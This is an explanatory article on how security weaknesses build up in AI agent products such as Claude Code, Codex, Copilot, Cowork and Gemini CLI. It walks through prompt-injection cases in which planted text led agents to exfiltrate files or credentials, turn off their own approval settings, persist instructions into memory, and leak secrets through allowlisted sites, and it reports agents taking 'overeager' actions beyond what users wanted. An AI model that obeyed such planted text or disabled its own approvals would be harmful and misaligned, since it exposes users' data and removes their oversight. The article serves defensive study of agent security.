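# How security flaws build up in fast-moving AI agent products

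## What does it mean for security flaws to build up in an AI agent product?

Security flaws build up in an AI agent product when it gains new weaknesses faster than its makers remove old ones, or when new access makes the old weaknesses more harmful. An AI agent is a product in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. It may open files, run programs, browse the web or send messages on a user's behalf. Coding agents, a common kind, work inside a programmer's project. Vendors release new versions frequently, and these tend to add more tools, longer unattended runs and lasting access to the user's accounts. This section is about flaws in the agent itself, not the insecure code that agents write for their users, which people often call "security debt".

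### A coding agent at work

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why the tests for the invoicing module are failing and fix the problem. The language model can only produce text. The harness, which is the software around the model, does everything else, including running the model's tool calls and enforcing permissions and approvals. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its glossary, which describes its coding agent Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

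*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness and the model work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the vendor's instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on the folder the agent is working in and, at the end, the programmer's request. The model replies with either a message for the programmer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the project's files. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for a single request from the programmer before the model produces a closing message.

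Eventually the model in the invoicing job requests the command that runs the test suite, a case Anthropic's documentation uses to illustrate approvals. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness stops and shows the command to the programmer, who can allow it once, refuse it, or allow it and not be asked again. The last choice saves a rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Approval for editing files, by contrast, lapses when the session ends. The saved rule is a standing permission, meaning access or approval granted once that stays in force for later actions. The programmer has approved the name of a command, but what the command does depends on the test files, and by next month those may be different files, some of them written by the agent.

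An allowlist is a list of commands, senders or sites that the harness accepts without asking. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach, whether or not anyone approved the action. In Codex, OpenAI separates the sandbox mode, which sets what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which sets when it must ask. Bolin notes that the sandbox applies only to Codex's own command-line tool, and that tools the user connects from outside have to enforce their own guardrails.

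Products differ in how much of this a person sees. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into four levels of autonomy, from systems that only recommend to systems that plan and execute with little or no human intervention. The survey points out that the same model can power products at different levels, because the level depends on whether a human approves an action before it happens. A vendor can therefore make a product more autonomous by changing a default. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions start in an "auto mode", in which a separate model reviews most actions in place of the user.

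The programmer may also install a skill or plugin, an add-on of instructions or code for the agent. A Claude Code skill is a text file of instructions that the model loads when it seems relevant to a task, and a plugin can bundle several skills with programs that supply new tools. Both add a third party's text to the prompt alongside the programmer's own.

### Instructions and data in one stream

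Now suppose that, while looking for the fault, the agent opens the documentation of a library the project uses, where someone has planted a sentence telling AI tools to send the project's passwords to an outside address. If the model acts on the sentence, the attack is a successful prompt injection, meaning that the model has treated text the agent read as instructions, although the user did not give them.

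The weakness follows from the loop, because the harness adds the library's documentation to the same prompt that holds the programmer's request. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, explains how this differs from older attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and a careless program passes them to the database as part of its own command. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database engine separately, so the engine can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from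 all the tokens so far, including those in any sentence an attacker has planted.

Vendors do try to mark the difference between instructions and data. Codex gives every item in its prompt a role, such as developer or user, which indicates how much weight the content should have. Developers also label untrusted passages and train models to prefer instructions over anything in the data that resembles an instruction. David C objects that these measures all add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. They lower an attacker's chances, but attacks can still succeed. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. That is a judgement based on how current models work, and it has not been proved for every possible future model. Anthropic likewise tells Claude Code's users that its protections reduce the risk and that no system is completely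 immune.

A vendor can limit the consequences with controls that sit outside the model and do not depend on its judgement. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes one such design, called CaMeL. It turns the user's request into a restricted program, tracks where each piece of data came from and applies its security rules when the program runs. Planted text may still mislead the model that reads it, but it cannot silently take over the commands.

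### Bugs, design flaws and patches

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyzed eight widely used coding agents and found 15 security issues, ranging from coding bugs to design flaws. One agent checked commands against its allowlist by looking for an approved name anywhere in the line, when it should have worked out which program would run. This is a coding bug because the programmers had the right rule in mind but wrote the wrong test for it, and a small correction fixes it. Another agent relied on the model to mark whether each command needed the user's approval. Planted text can change how the model marks a command, so the approval step depends on the model it is meant to check. This is a design flaw, a weakness in how a product assigns trust, which correcting one line of code does not remove.

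The line between a bug and a design flaw is unclear in practice. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule for blocking a command matches the command's text, so the same program invoked in another form gets past it and the rule is not a security boundary. For limits that must hold, Anthropic recommends the sandbox. Each newly found form could look like a bug with a quick fix, but people will keep finding new ones because the design assumes that a command's text identifies what the command will do.

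The usual procedure for handling vulnerabilities suits bugs better than design flaws. Someone who finds a problem reports it privately to the vendor. Anthropic, for instance, takes reports through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, and asks for detailed steps to reproduce the problem and time to fix it before anyone goes public. The vendor confirms the report, writes a patch and ships it in a new version. It may then publish an advisory, a notice that usually lists the affected and fixed versions. Many vulnerabilities also get an entry with its own identifier in the public catalogue CVE. Users are safe only once they install the new version. A design flaw can go through the same steps, but there may be no version that fixes it.

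A patch that stops a reported attack may still leave the product vulnerable. The patch usually has to enforce a security invariant, a rule that must hold on every path through the code, such as "no file is written outside the workspace", but the report described only one path. As Garware (2026) points out in *Beyond the Patch*, replaying the reported attack against the new version shows only that this attack no longer works.

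### Four ways a flaw persists

A known flaw can survive into later releases, or into other products, in four ways.

- **It is left open.** The vendor has not patched it, has decided not to, or has no patch to offer. Lee and colleagues withheld the names of all eight products in 2025 because disclosure to the vendors was still under way, so readers of the paper could not tell which products had which problem, or whether a remedy existed yet.
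- **It is partly fixed.** An incomplete fix is a patch that blocks the reported attack but leaves the same security invariant breakable by another path, as in the agent framework PraisonAI, where a 2026 patch guarded two places that load outside code and missed an equivalent one.
- **It is carried into a derived product.** A company builds its agent on the published code of another, and the flaw comes along with the code. When the original project repairs it, the copy stays vulnerable until somebody brings the repair across.
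- **It is made again independently.** Two teams solve the same problem without sharing code and make the same mistake.

When several agents have the same flaw, the history of their code is needed to tell whether it was copied or introduced independently. Lee and colleagues report that seven of the eight agents they studied mishandled symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that redirect to another location, so a link inside the workspace could lead an agent outside it. They also found the closed-source agents similar enough in structure to the open-source ones to extend their analysis to them. Shared code would explain both findings, but so would separate teams approaching the same problem in the same way. The distinction matters because developers can apply a fix for the original code to its copies, whereas they have to find and fix independent mistakes in each product.

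### Accumulation and compounding

All four routes can make flaws accumulate, meaning that the number of open flaws rises. Flaws compound when those already present can do more damage, either because an attacker can combine them or because the agent has gained access to more. Either process can happen without the other. A product may collect dozens of small flaws inside a tight sandbox and remain fairly harmless. A release may also add no flaws but make the product far more dangerous by letting the agent read the user's email. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same prompt injection attack may achieve little against a sandboxed agent with few permissions, but expose private data if the agent can reach the whole file system and stored passwords.

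Flaws that seem minor on their own can be serious in combination. One agent in the study by Lee and colleagues kept its approval setting in a file inside the workspace. Because editing workspace files is much of a coding agent's job, the agent could change that file without asking. A planted instruction could therefore lead the agent to turn off its own approvals and then run commands that the user never sees. By combining flaws like these, the researchers ran commands of their choice on five of the eight agents and could extract data from anywhere on the machine on four, in each case without any action by the user.

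To see how flaws build up, suppose that each release of an agent adds six flaws and closes five old ones, and that one closure in five is an incomplete fix. These numbers are invented. Only four flaws are really removed, so the number of open flaws grows by 6 − 4 = 2 per release, or twenty after ten releases. Half of those twenty are listed as repaired, so someone who trusted every closure would expect an increase of only ten. With the same failure rate, the vendor would need to close 7.5 flaws per release to keep the number steady, because four fifths of 7.5 is six.

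Real products will not keep such regular rates. The count also treats all flaws alike, so a design flaw behind thirty separate reports counts the same as a mistake in one function. It does not account for compounding either.

Outsiders can observe little of this buildup. No one, including the vendor, knows about the six new flaws on the day of release, and each is found later or never. Independent researchers can search open-source code for flaws, but parts of some of the agents that Lee and colleagues studied ran on the vendors' own servers, where the team could observe only the agents' behaviour.

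Fixes are easier to see, provided the vendor announces them, but even then the record can mislead. Garware examined a flaw in CrewAI, a framework for building agents, that let a file-writing tool write outside its folder. The CVE entry pointed to the code change without naming a fixed version, and outside databases listed any release after 1.10.2rc1 as safe by inference. Garware's harmless test still wrote outside the folder in version 1.11.0 but could not in 1.11.1. Anyone who relied on the databases and installed 1.11.0 would still have had the flaw while believing it was fixed.

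The number of advisories is a poor measure of how many flaws remain open. It rises when more people look for flaws, and it depends on who is counting. For the open-source agent OpenClaw, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) draws on 470 advisories filed by mid-April 2026, while *ASTELD* (2026) cites public trackers that listed somewhat over 100 within five months of the product's breakthrough.

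The share of incomplete fixes is even harder to measure, because somebody has to read each patch, find a second path to the same invariant and test it. Garware did this for one pair of paths in one product and makes no claim about how common the problem is, so that work offers no measured figure to compare with the "one in five" in the worked count.

An agent's access is much easier for outsiders to see than its flaws, because vendors advertise new tools, connections to outside accounts and looser approval modes as features and describe them in their documentation. Even without knowing how many flaws an agent has, outsiders can track much of what an attacker could reach by exploiting them.

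## How do wider permissions make an old weakness more dangerous?

When a new release gives an assistant access to email, planted text that once caused only a wrong answer can let an attacker steal mail, even if the text and the model's tendency to obey it haven't changed. This is easier to follow with a hypothetical assistant, because in a real product the model usually changes along with the permissions.

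### One weakness through four releases

Suppose a company sells an assistant whose model occasionally follows instructions planted in what it reads, and this tendency never changes. The first release answers questions about web pages using copies the company has already stored. It never contacts outside sites, so it can't leak information the way an agent that can open any web address can, by writing the information into the address. The worst that planted text can do is corrupt an answer, for instance by making the assistant give a fraudster's phone number to a user who asked for their bank's.

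The second release also reads the user's mail, so private messages and text planted by an attacker can now end up in the same prompt. Attackers no longer need the user to ask about a page they control, because anyone with the user's email address can send the assistant something to read. The assistant still can't send anything out, so at worst it misreports what is in the inbox, perhaps by leaving out the bank's warning about a suspicious payment.

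With the third release, the assistant can send mail, though the user has to approve each message. An attacker can now steal anything in the mailbox if the user approves a draft without noticing the wrong recipient or the extra attachment.

The fourth release automatically works through the inbox every morning, and a standing permission replaces the approvals. Many services let people reset a password with a code sent by email, so an attacker can request a reset, have the assistant forward the code and take over the account. In the worst case, the user loses every account that depends on the mailbox. The planted message also stays in the inbox, so the model may later follow an instruction it ignored at first.

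A model that resists most attacks can still fail when an attacker keeps trying. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in late May 2026, cites a benchmark from the firm Gray Swan. Roughly 0.1% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, but the rate rose to 5 to 6% when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. Anthropic's engineers divide risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. They argue that better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with every increase in capability and access.

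### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) named three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an external communication channel that could carry the data out. He predicts that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. The invented assistant has all three as of its third release.

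Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which credits Willison's idea as one of its inspirations, turns the warning into a rule for designers. It applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
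- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously. Its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule therefore permits the assistant's third release, where the user approves each message, and forbids the fourth. In Meta's own example, also an email assistant, the designers can comply by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or restricting whom it can write to without approval.

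Willison's three capabilities concern theft, so they don't cover an agent that deletes a project folder or orders unwanted goods. Meta covers such cases by including changes of state in C. But Meta's diagram, as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it, labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which is too strong. For example, an agent that reads suggestions from the public and edits a town's events page has A and C but no private data, yet a planted suggestion could still make it erase the page. A defender of the rule could answer that the page is a sensitive system, so the agent also has B. But if everything an attacker might want to damage counts as sensitive, hardly any agent could have A and C without B. Meta is more careful in its text, where it promises only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection and warns that a compliant design can still fail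 when a user blindly confirms a warning.

Both approaches also rely on designers to recognise every way data can leave the system. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses a Microsoft agent that could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images stored on outside websites, and opening a message made the user's computer request those images. The requests could carry data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files from OneDrive. A rule that allowed mail only to trusted recipients would not have stopped this, because the recipient was the user.

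### The Files API case

By October 2025, Anthropic had given the code-running tool in its Claude chat service limited network access. By default, the tool could reach only an allowlist of sites, most of which distribute software packages. In *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger pointed out that the list also included the address of Anthropic's own API, the interface through which other programs use Claude. Part of that interface, the Files API, accepts uploads of up to 30 megabytes and stores each file in the account whose key comes with the request. Planted text could therefore give Claude an attacker's key and get it to upload the user's data to the attacker's account through an address that Anthropic had approved.

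In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asked Claude to summarise a document. Text planted in the document led Claude to look up the user's last conversation, save it as a file and upload it. The attack worked the first time, but Claude then kept refusing it until Rehberger rewrote the planted text.

Rehberger reported the problem through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. On 30 October the company confirmed that data theft of this kind was in scope after all and blamed the closure on a mistake in its process. To fix the problem, Rehberger had suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

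Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that can use a folder on the user's own computer, on 12 January 2026, 79 days after the report. Two days later, the security firm PromptArmor reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the same route was open in the new product, and Willison (2026) discussed the finding that day in a post of the same title. In PromptArmor's test, a user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and uploaded a file that posed as a skill and contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for an analysis, Cowork uploaded a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to the attacker's account, without asking for approval at any point.

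PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 also sent customer records out by the same route, although PromptArmor describes that model as more resilient to injection. The firm gives no success rates, so the tests don't show how often the attack works on either model.

In mid-January PromptArmor described the underlying flaw as "acknowledged but not remediated". On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer in which the agent's code runs. Anthropic confirmed a fix in its May account. Cowork's network filter had checked only the destination of each request, and the attack used a legitimate destination. A new filter inside the virtual machine passes requests to the API only if they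 carry that machine's own session token, so it rejects an attacker's key. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix in October. Anthropic does not date its fix and describes it only for Cowork, so it is unclear whether the chat tool received it too.

Data could leave both products by the same route, but an attacker could reach more of it in Cowork. In chat, Claude's code ran on Anthropic's servers with no access to the user's computer, and Rehberger took a past conversation. In Cowork, an attacker could take files from a working folder. The designers believed the allowlist had removed external communication, the third part of Willison's trifecta. Anthropic now advises treating each approved address as permission to use every function available there.

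### Agents that can change their own settings

In the cases so far, the vendor or the user widened the agent's permissions. An agent that can edit its own settings can widen them itself, as Lee and colleagues found with one of their eight coding agents. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger describes this happening in Microsoft's coding agent for the editor VS Code. Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without asking, including the project's settings file, where an experimental setting turned off all requests for approval. Text planted in source code or on a web page could make Copilot turn on that setting and then run commands without the developer's consent. This allowed remote code execution, which means an attacker could run programs of their choice on the developer's machine.

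The permission to edit project files effectively included every other permission that the approvals protected, though it looked modest. A designer who examines permissions one at a time will miss this, so the designer also has to check which files control the harness.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. A few weeks later Microsoft told him it was already tracking the problem, and it released a fix in its August 2025 security update. At least two other researchers had found the flaw independently. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* lists 17.14.12 as the first fixed version of Visual Studio 2022, a related Microsoft product. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the official catalogue entry, the United States cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation as of 13 August 2025. When Microsoft asked for more information, Rehberger had found other files in the project folder that could also lead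 to code execution. He adds in his post that an agent could overwrite the settings of other agents, which developers often keep in the same folder. In a post collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* page, another researcher claimed on 27 November 2025 to have bypassed the fix and said that Microsoft had issued a second patch. The post gives only the researcher's own account.

The same weakness was still common a year later. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui et al., September 2026) reported on 12 agent harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. When users switched off approvals, ten of the 12 agents could change their own configuration files. Claude Code and Aider still asked the user first. An agent in that mode already runs commands without asking, but a changed configuration also remains in force after the agent restarts. An injection during one unattended job can therefore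 add tools or instructions that affect a later job, even one that the user intended to supervise.

A settings file can also be dangerous before the agent edits anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code processing material from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, a settings file that an attacker had put in a shared project could run a command as soon as a developer opened Claude Code there. Claude Code now waits to read such settings until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

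### How planted text gains authority and lasts

Besides settings, a harness takes instructions from places such as memory files, where an agent keeps the user's preferences and project notes, and the descriptions of installed skills. Li and colleagues use the term "context privilege escalation" for the movement of an attacker's text from a less trusted place into a more trusted or more lasting one.

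They describe each source of text by its content *s*, its role *ρ* and its scope *σ*. The role sets how much weight the model should give the text. OpenAI's roles, from highest to lowest, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The scope determines where the harness will load the text again: only in the current session, in every session on one project, or in all of the user's projects. If an attacker's text moves from source *j* to source *k*, it gains authority when *ρ<sub>j</sub>* < *ρ<sub>k</sub>*, gains reach when *σ<sub>j</sub>* < *σ<sub>k</sub>*, and can gain both in a single move.

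An agent might read a web page that contains text planted by an attacker. The page enters the prompt as tool output, with the lowest priority, and would normally disappear when the session ends. But if the agent follows a planted instruction to save a note in the project's memory file, the harness will load that note along with the user's real preferences the next time the user starts the agent. The note then has a higher-priority role than the page had, even if the attacker has since deleted the page.

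In some products, the harness itself can load untrusted text, such as file names or the messages attached to recent code changes, into a high-priority part of the prompt. A stranger can then place text there by proposing a change to a shared project. Vendors also disagree about how much authority similar material deserves. Codex and Claude Code load a project's instruction file in the user role, while six of the other harnesses, including Cline and OpenClaw, load it in the system role.

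Li and colleagues built a tool to look for such paths automatically. It confirmed 282 sources of text across the 12 harnesses, 183 of which entered the prompt in the system role. The tool then listed 1,761 paths by which text could move to a source with a higher role or wider scope. To test each path, it planted a harmless instruction in the lower source and ran the agent. Then it removed the original instruction, restarted the agent with an unrelated task and checked whether the agent still followed the copy. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the instruction reached the higher source on 1,315 paths, and the agent followed it on 1,034, nearly three in five of all the paths tested.

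These figures do not measure how often real attacks would succeed, because the tool placed an instruction in the lower source each time. A real attacker must first get text there and past the model. Many of the paths also share a source, so they are not all separate flaws. The evidence for persistence is strong because the agent could not have read the original instruction again after the restart. The evidence about authority is weaker because agents obeyed text in a higher role, but there is no matching count for the same text left in its original role.

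The number of paths can also grow much faster than the number of features. A path connects two sources, so each new source may form paths with many existing sources. Claude Code had 15 confirmed sources and 51 possible paths. OpenClaw had less than three times as many sources (41) but about nine times as many paths (468). An attacker can combine a new kind of memory file with everything the harness already loads, even if the vendor sees the file as one small feature.

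Persistence also exposes a gap in Meta's Rule of Two. Meta applies the rule to one session at a time and treats a new session with an empty prompt as a fresh start. Suppose an agent browses the web in the morning without access to private data, then works on private files in the afternoon without reading anything from outside. Each session complies with the rule, but if the morning session saved an attacker's instruction to memory, the afternoon session begins with that instruction in its prompt.

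Li and colleagues reported what they found to the makers of all 12 harnesses. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline had released versions that reduce the risk. The researchers also want vendors to list publicly everything a harness loads, with the role and scope of each source. In May, Anthropic had warned that a growing share of an agent's prompt persists between sessions, and it expected that harnesses would increasingly need to check saved material at startup.

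### The case for granting access anyway

Vendors grant these permissions because agents are of little use without them. A coding agent that cannot read files or run programs can only offer advice. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine there, and the company says it makes its developers more productive. Refusing access also has a downside, which grows as agents become able to do more of the work.

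Asking for approval at every step is a poor compromise. In Anthropic's usage data, people approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupted the agent more often. The Rule of Two relies on human approval for the most dangerous combination, and Meta concedes that approval may be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background.

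Claude Code's auto mode spares users many of these requests, but Anthropic reports that it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. The 17% figure does not measure how well auto mode catches planted instructions. According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin expects that better models may eventually need fewer confirmations, but says that people must monitor the models' actions carefully for now.

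Limiting what an agent can access and change can reduce the risk and the number of interruptions. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocked network access by default and confined changes to the workspace, requests for approval fell by 84%. Such limits also work when the user has been fooled. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, little marked it as an attack, but a sandbox that blocked the connection or hid the credentials would have stopped the theft.

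How much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness depends on where the vendor puts it. Cowork's users lost nothing when Anthropic stopped the agent from uploading files to strangers' accounts. The hypothetical mail assistant would be harder to restrict. If it could write only to the user's existing contacts, it could still handle much of an ordinary inbox, and a stranger could no longer have it forward a password code. If it could not read mail from strangers, it would be safer still, but it would miss much of the mail people want help with.

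## Why can a security fix leave the same flaw open?

A fix can be incomplete because another tool in the product breaks the same rule. Suppose an agent must never write files outside its workspace, and a researcher shows that its file-saving tool will do so if a file name points to a parent folder. The vendor makes the tool reject such names, which stops the researcher's attack. But the agent also has a tool for unpacking archives, which accepts any file name an archive contains. An attacker can still write files outside the workspace by having the agent unpack an archive with such names in it.

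A patch can also fail in the same place the report pointed to. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a case in one of Linux's file systems. Developers set an upper limit on a number read from disk, but the code stored the number in a form that allows negative values, so a very large number could turn negative and pass the check. A second patch corrected this 18 days later.

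Trying unusual inputs can reveal a mistake like the one in Linux. To find the archive tool, somebody has to search the code for other places that write files.

### Testing the rule as well as the attack

Garware's study, from November 2026, sets out a way to check whether a fix has restored the invariant. It covers four agent frameworks.

Garware starts with the advisory and the code change made to fix the flaw. The next step is to install the versions from before and after the fix in separate environments and repeat the reported attack on each, replacing anything dangerous with a harmless stand-in. For example, planted code might only create a marker file to show that it ran.

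The next step is to search the source code for a second path to the same boundary and test it too. This path should go through a different function, because rewording the original input would only test the same check again.

Each path also needs a positive control, which is an authorised action at the same boundary that should succeed. Without one, a broken installation that blocks every action could appear secure because it also blocks the attack.

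Each run gets one of three verdicts. If the control succeeds and the forbidden effect occurs, the verdict is a violation. If the control succeeds and the effect does not occur, the verdict is "no violation observed", which holds only for that test, version and configuration. If the control fails, the run is inconclusive, even if the forbidden effect occurred. This last rule prevents a false all-clear, but it can also hide a real violation when the control fails for an unrelated reason.

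Garware also checked the test itself in 14 trial scenarios. Two used a working set-up, and the other 12 contained a deliberate fault, such as a missing function or a marker file left over from an earlier run. The test gave the expected verdict in all 14. In a separate trial on the framework Agno, an old marker with a fixed name made a run look like a violation. To prevent this, the PraisonAI test writes a new code into the marker for each run and ignores any marker without that code.

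### The second path in PraisonAI

PraisonAI loads its tools by name, and some of those names can refer to code in a local folder. An untrusted name must not make PraisonAI run local code unless the operator has turned on the setting that allows it. The patch for CVE-2026-40287 added a check of that setting, but not in the code that loads tools through a template.

With the switch off, Garware's tests gave these results:

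| PraisonAI version | Reported path | Second path |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

Anyone who only replayed the original attack against 4.6.31 would have concluded that the problem was gone. When Garware turned the switch on, both paths ran the planted code, so the tests were reaching the right part of the program. The second path also has its own identifier, CVE-2026-44334, and its advisory describes it as a bypass of the earlier patch, so the finding doesn't depend on Garware alone.

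The advisory material also gave the wrong version number for the first fix. It named 4.5.139, but Garware examined the packages that users download and found the new check only from 4.5.140 onwards. Users who installed 4.5.139 therefore still had both paths open.

These tests called PraisonAI's loading functions directly, with the planted file already in place. They show how the boundary behaves once an attacker's input reaches it, but do not cover the earlier part of the attack, in which a request arrives over the network. Garware also notes that another loading path in PraisonAI, already public, had no patch as of November 2026. The study does not test that path because the flaw was still open.

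### Five tests before and after a fix

Garware ran five more tests, on the frameworks Langroid, Agno and CrewAI. Each compared a vulnerable version with a later one, and in all five, the later version no longer had the violation.

| Framework and component | Rule | Violation seen | No violation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid, file tools | Reading and writing stay inside the workspace | 0.63.0 | 0.64.0 |
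| Langroid, data calculations | A formula cannot reach dangerous built-in functions | 0.65.1 | 0.65.2 |
| Langroid, tool requests | Only an authorised sender can start a tool | 0.65.2 | 0.65.3 |
| Agno, Python tools | Reading stays inside the chosen folder | 2.3.23 | 2.3.24 |
| CrewAI, file writer | Writing stays inside the chosen folder | 1.11.0 | 1.11.1 |

These five tests varied the input only along the reported path. They support the vendors' fixes on that path, but they could not have found a gap like PraisonAI's. For the Langroid calculation and tool-request flaws, Garware also sent the attacker's text through the framework's normal message handling and got the same verdicts. That is stronger evidence than the PraisonAI test provides, because it shows that such text can reach the vulnerable code in ordinary use.

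The Langroid calculation flaw also shows that people can disagree about whether a fix was incomplete. Two earlier advisories had dealt with the tool's default mode. In some earlier releases, Garware's test still reached the dangerous functions in a "trusted" mode, but the study does not count this as an incomplete fix because the earlier patches were never meant to protect that mode. A later advisory classified the trusted mode's behaviour as a vulnerability, and its title describes the mitigation as "incomplete". The earlier fixes fell short if the rule is that no formula may reach those functions in any mode, but nothing in these tests counts against them if the rule covers only the default mode.

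Outside databases had listed a wrong guess for the version that fixed CrewAI's flaw. Garware did not test every prerelease in between, so 1.11.1 may not have been the first safe release. When the paper appeared, Garware had not yet reported the error to CrewAI's maintainers or the database.

Garware chose the cases by hand, looking for recent vulnerabilities with a clear pair of versions to test offline. Only PraisonAI showed a difference between two paths in the same version, so the study shows that replay can mislead, but not how often. Garware ran every test, with help from AI, and nobody else has reproduced the results. Garware also discovered one of the Langroid flaws, which the study uses only to calibrate the method.

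### When each patch moves the boundary

In PraisonAI, a second patch closed the path that the first had missed. Elad Meged needed several rounds with Anthropic. He is a founding engineer at Novee Security, where he builds AI agents for automated penetration testing (authorized attacks to find weaknesses in systems), so his firm has a commercial interest in the subject.

One of Meged's targets was Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub's automated workflows. Such a workflow might respond to a stranger's bug report without anyone checking each step, and it may hold secrets, including keys to Anthropic's services and to the code repository. Meged tested the action in Anthropic's own repository with its default settings, so a customer's configuration mistake could not have caused the results.

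Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes three findings, each made after Anthropic had patched the previous one. Claude Code ran 23 security checks on commands. In the first finding, the checks treated one option in a command as harmless text, but the program that received it treated it as the location of another program to run. This gave the researcher, Meged, remote code execution. Anthropic then removed access to the command shell, but Meged extracted secrets using read commands that the harness approved automatically.

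The last route used Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Claude Code's page-fetching tool had standing permission to visit any page there, including pages an attacker controlled. Planted text could make the agent request an attacker's files in a pattern that encoded a secret. Hugging Face publishes download counts, so the attacker could then read the secret from those counts without the agent ever connecting to the attacker directly.

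Anthropic's record of this flaw, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), is dated 23 June 2026. It lists every version from 0.2.54 up to the fix in 2.1.163 as affected and rates the severity as medium, at 6.0 out of 10. CISA recorded no known exploitation as of that day. An advisory from February, OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), had already described another way to make the same tool contact an attacker's site without permission. There, Claude Code had not checked thoroughly enough whether an address belonged to a trusted site. In the Hugging Face case, the site was on the trusted list, so even a perfect address check would not have helped.

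In the Help Net Security interview *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged said he could tell from each patch where Anthropic had redrawn the boundary, and therefore where to look next. He said the fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy" and that each one closed the specific hole. He described the problem as attacks becoming harder to detect with each round.

Others also found flaws in the same product. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Claude Code Action could expose a workflow's secrets through its file-reading tool. That month, The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* included researcher RyotaK's claim that he had reported about 50 separate ways around Claude Code's permission system, a sign that command filters can fail often. The figure is his own count, and some of the 50 may share a cause.

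### Gemini CLI and Codex

Meged found related weaknesses in the coding agents of Google and OpenAI. Google's advisory, published on 24 April 2026, covers two problems in Gemini CLI and has the highest possible severity score, 10.0 (OSV, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, 2026). It credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security.

When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it automatically trusted the settings in whatever folder it was given. In a workflow that reviewed code from strangers, an attacker could supply those settings. Gemini CLI also had a mode that skipped approvals and ignored the details of the operator's allowlist, so allowing one harmless command in effect allowed every command.

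According to Witts, Meged also got past a measure that removed secrets from the environment of the commands Gemini CLI ran. A command could still read the secrets from the program that had started it.

Google repaired the allowlist and also changed the rule for folders. From version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI loads a folder's settings only if the operator has explicitly trusted the folder, even when it runs unattended. Google warned that this would break some existing workflows. The protection still depends on the operator, however. For workflows that handle material from strangers, Google tells operators to follow its hardening guidance and then mark the folder as trusted. If an operator marks the folder as trusted without following the guidance, Gemini CLI loads the settings much as it did before.

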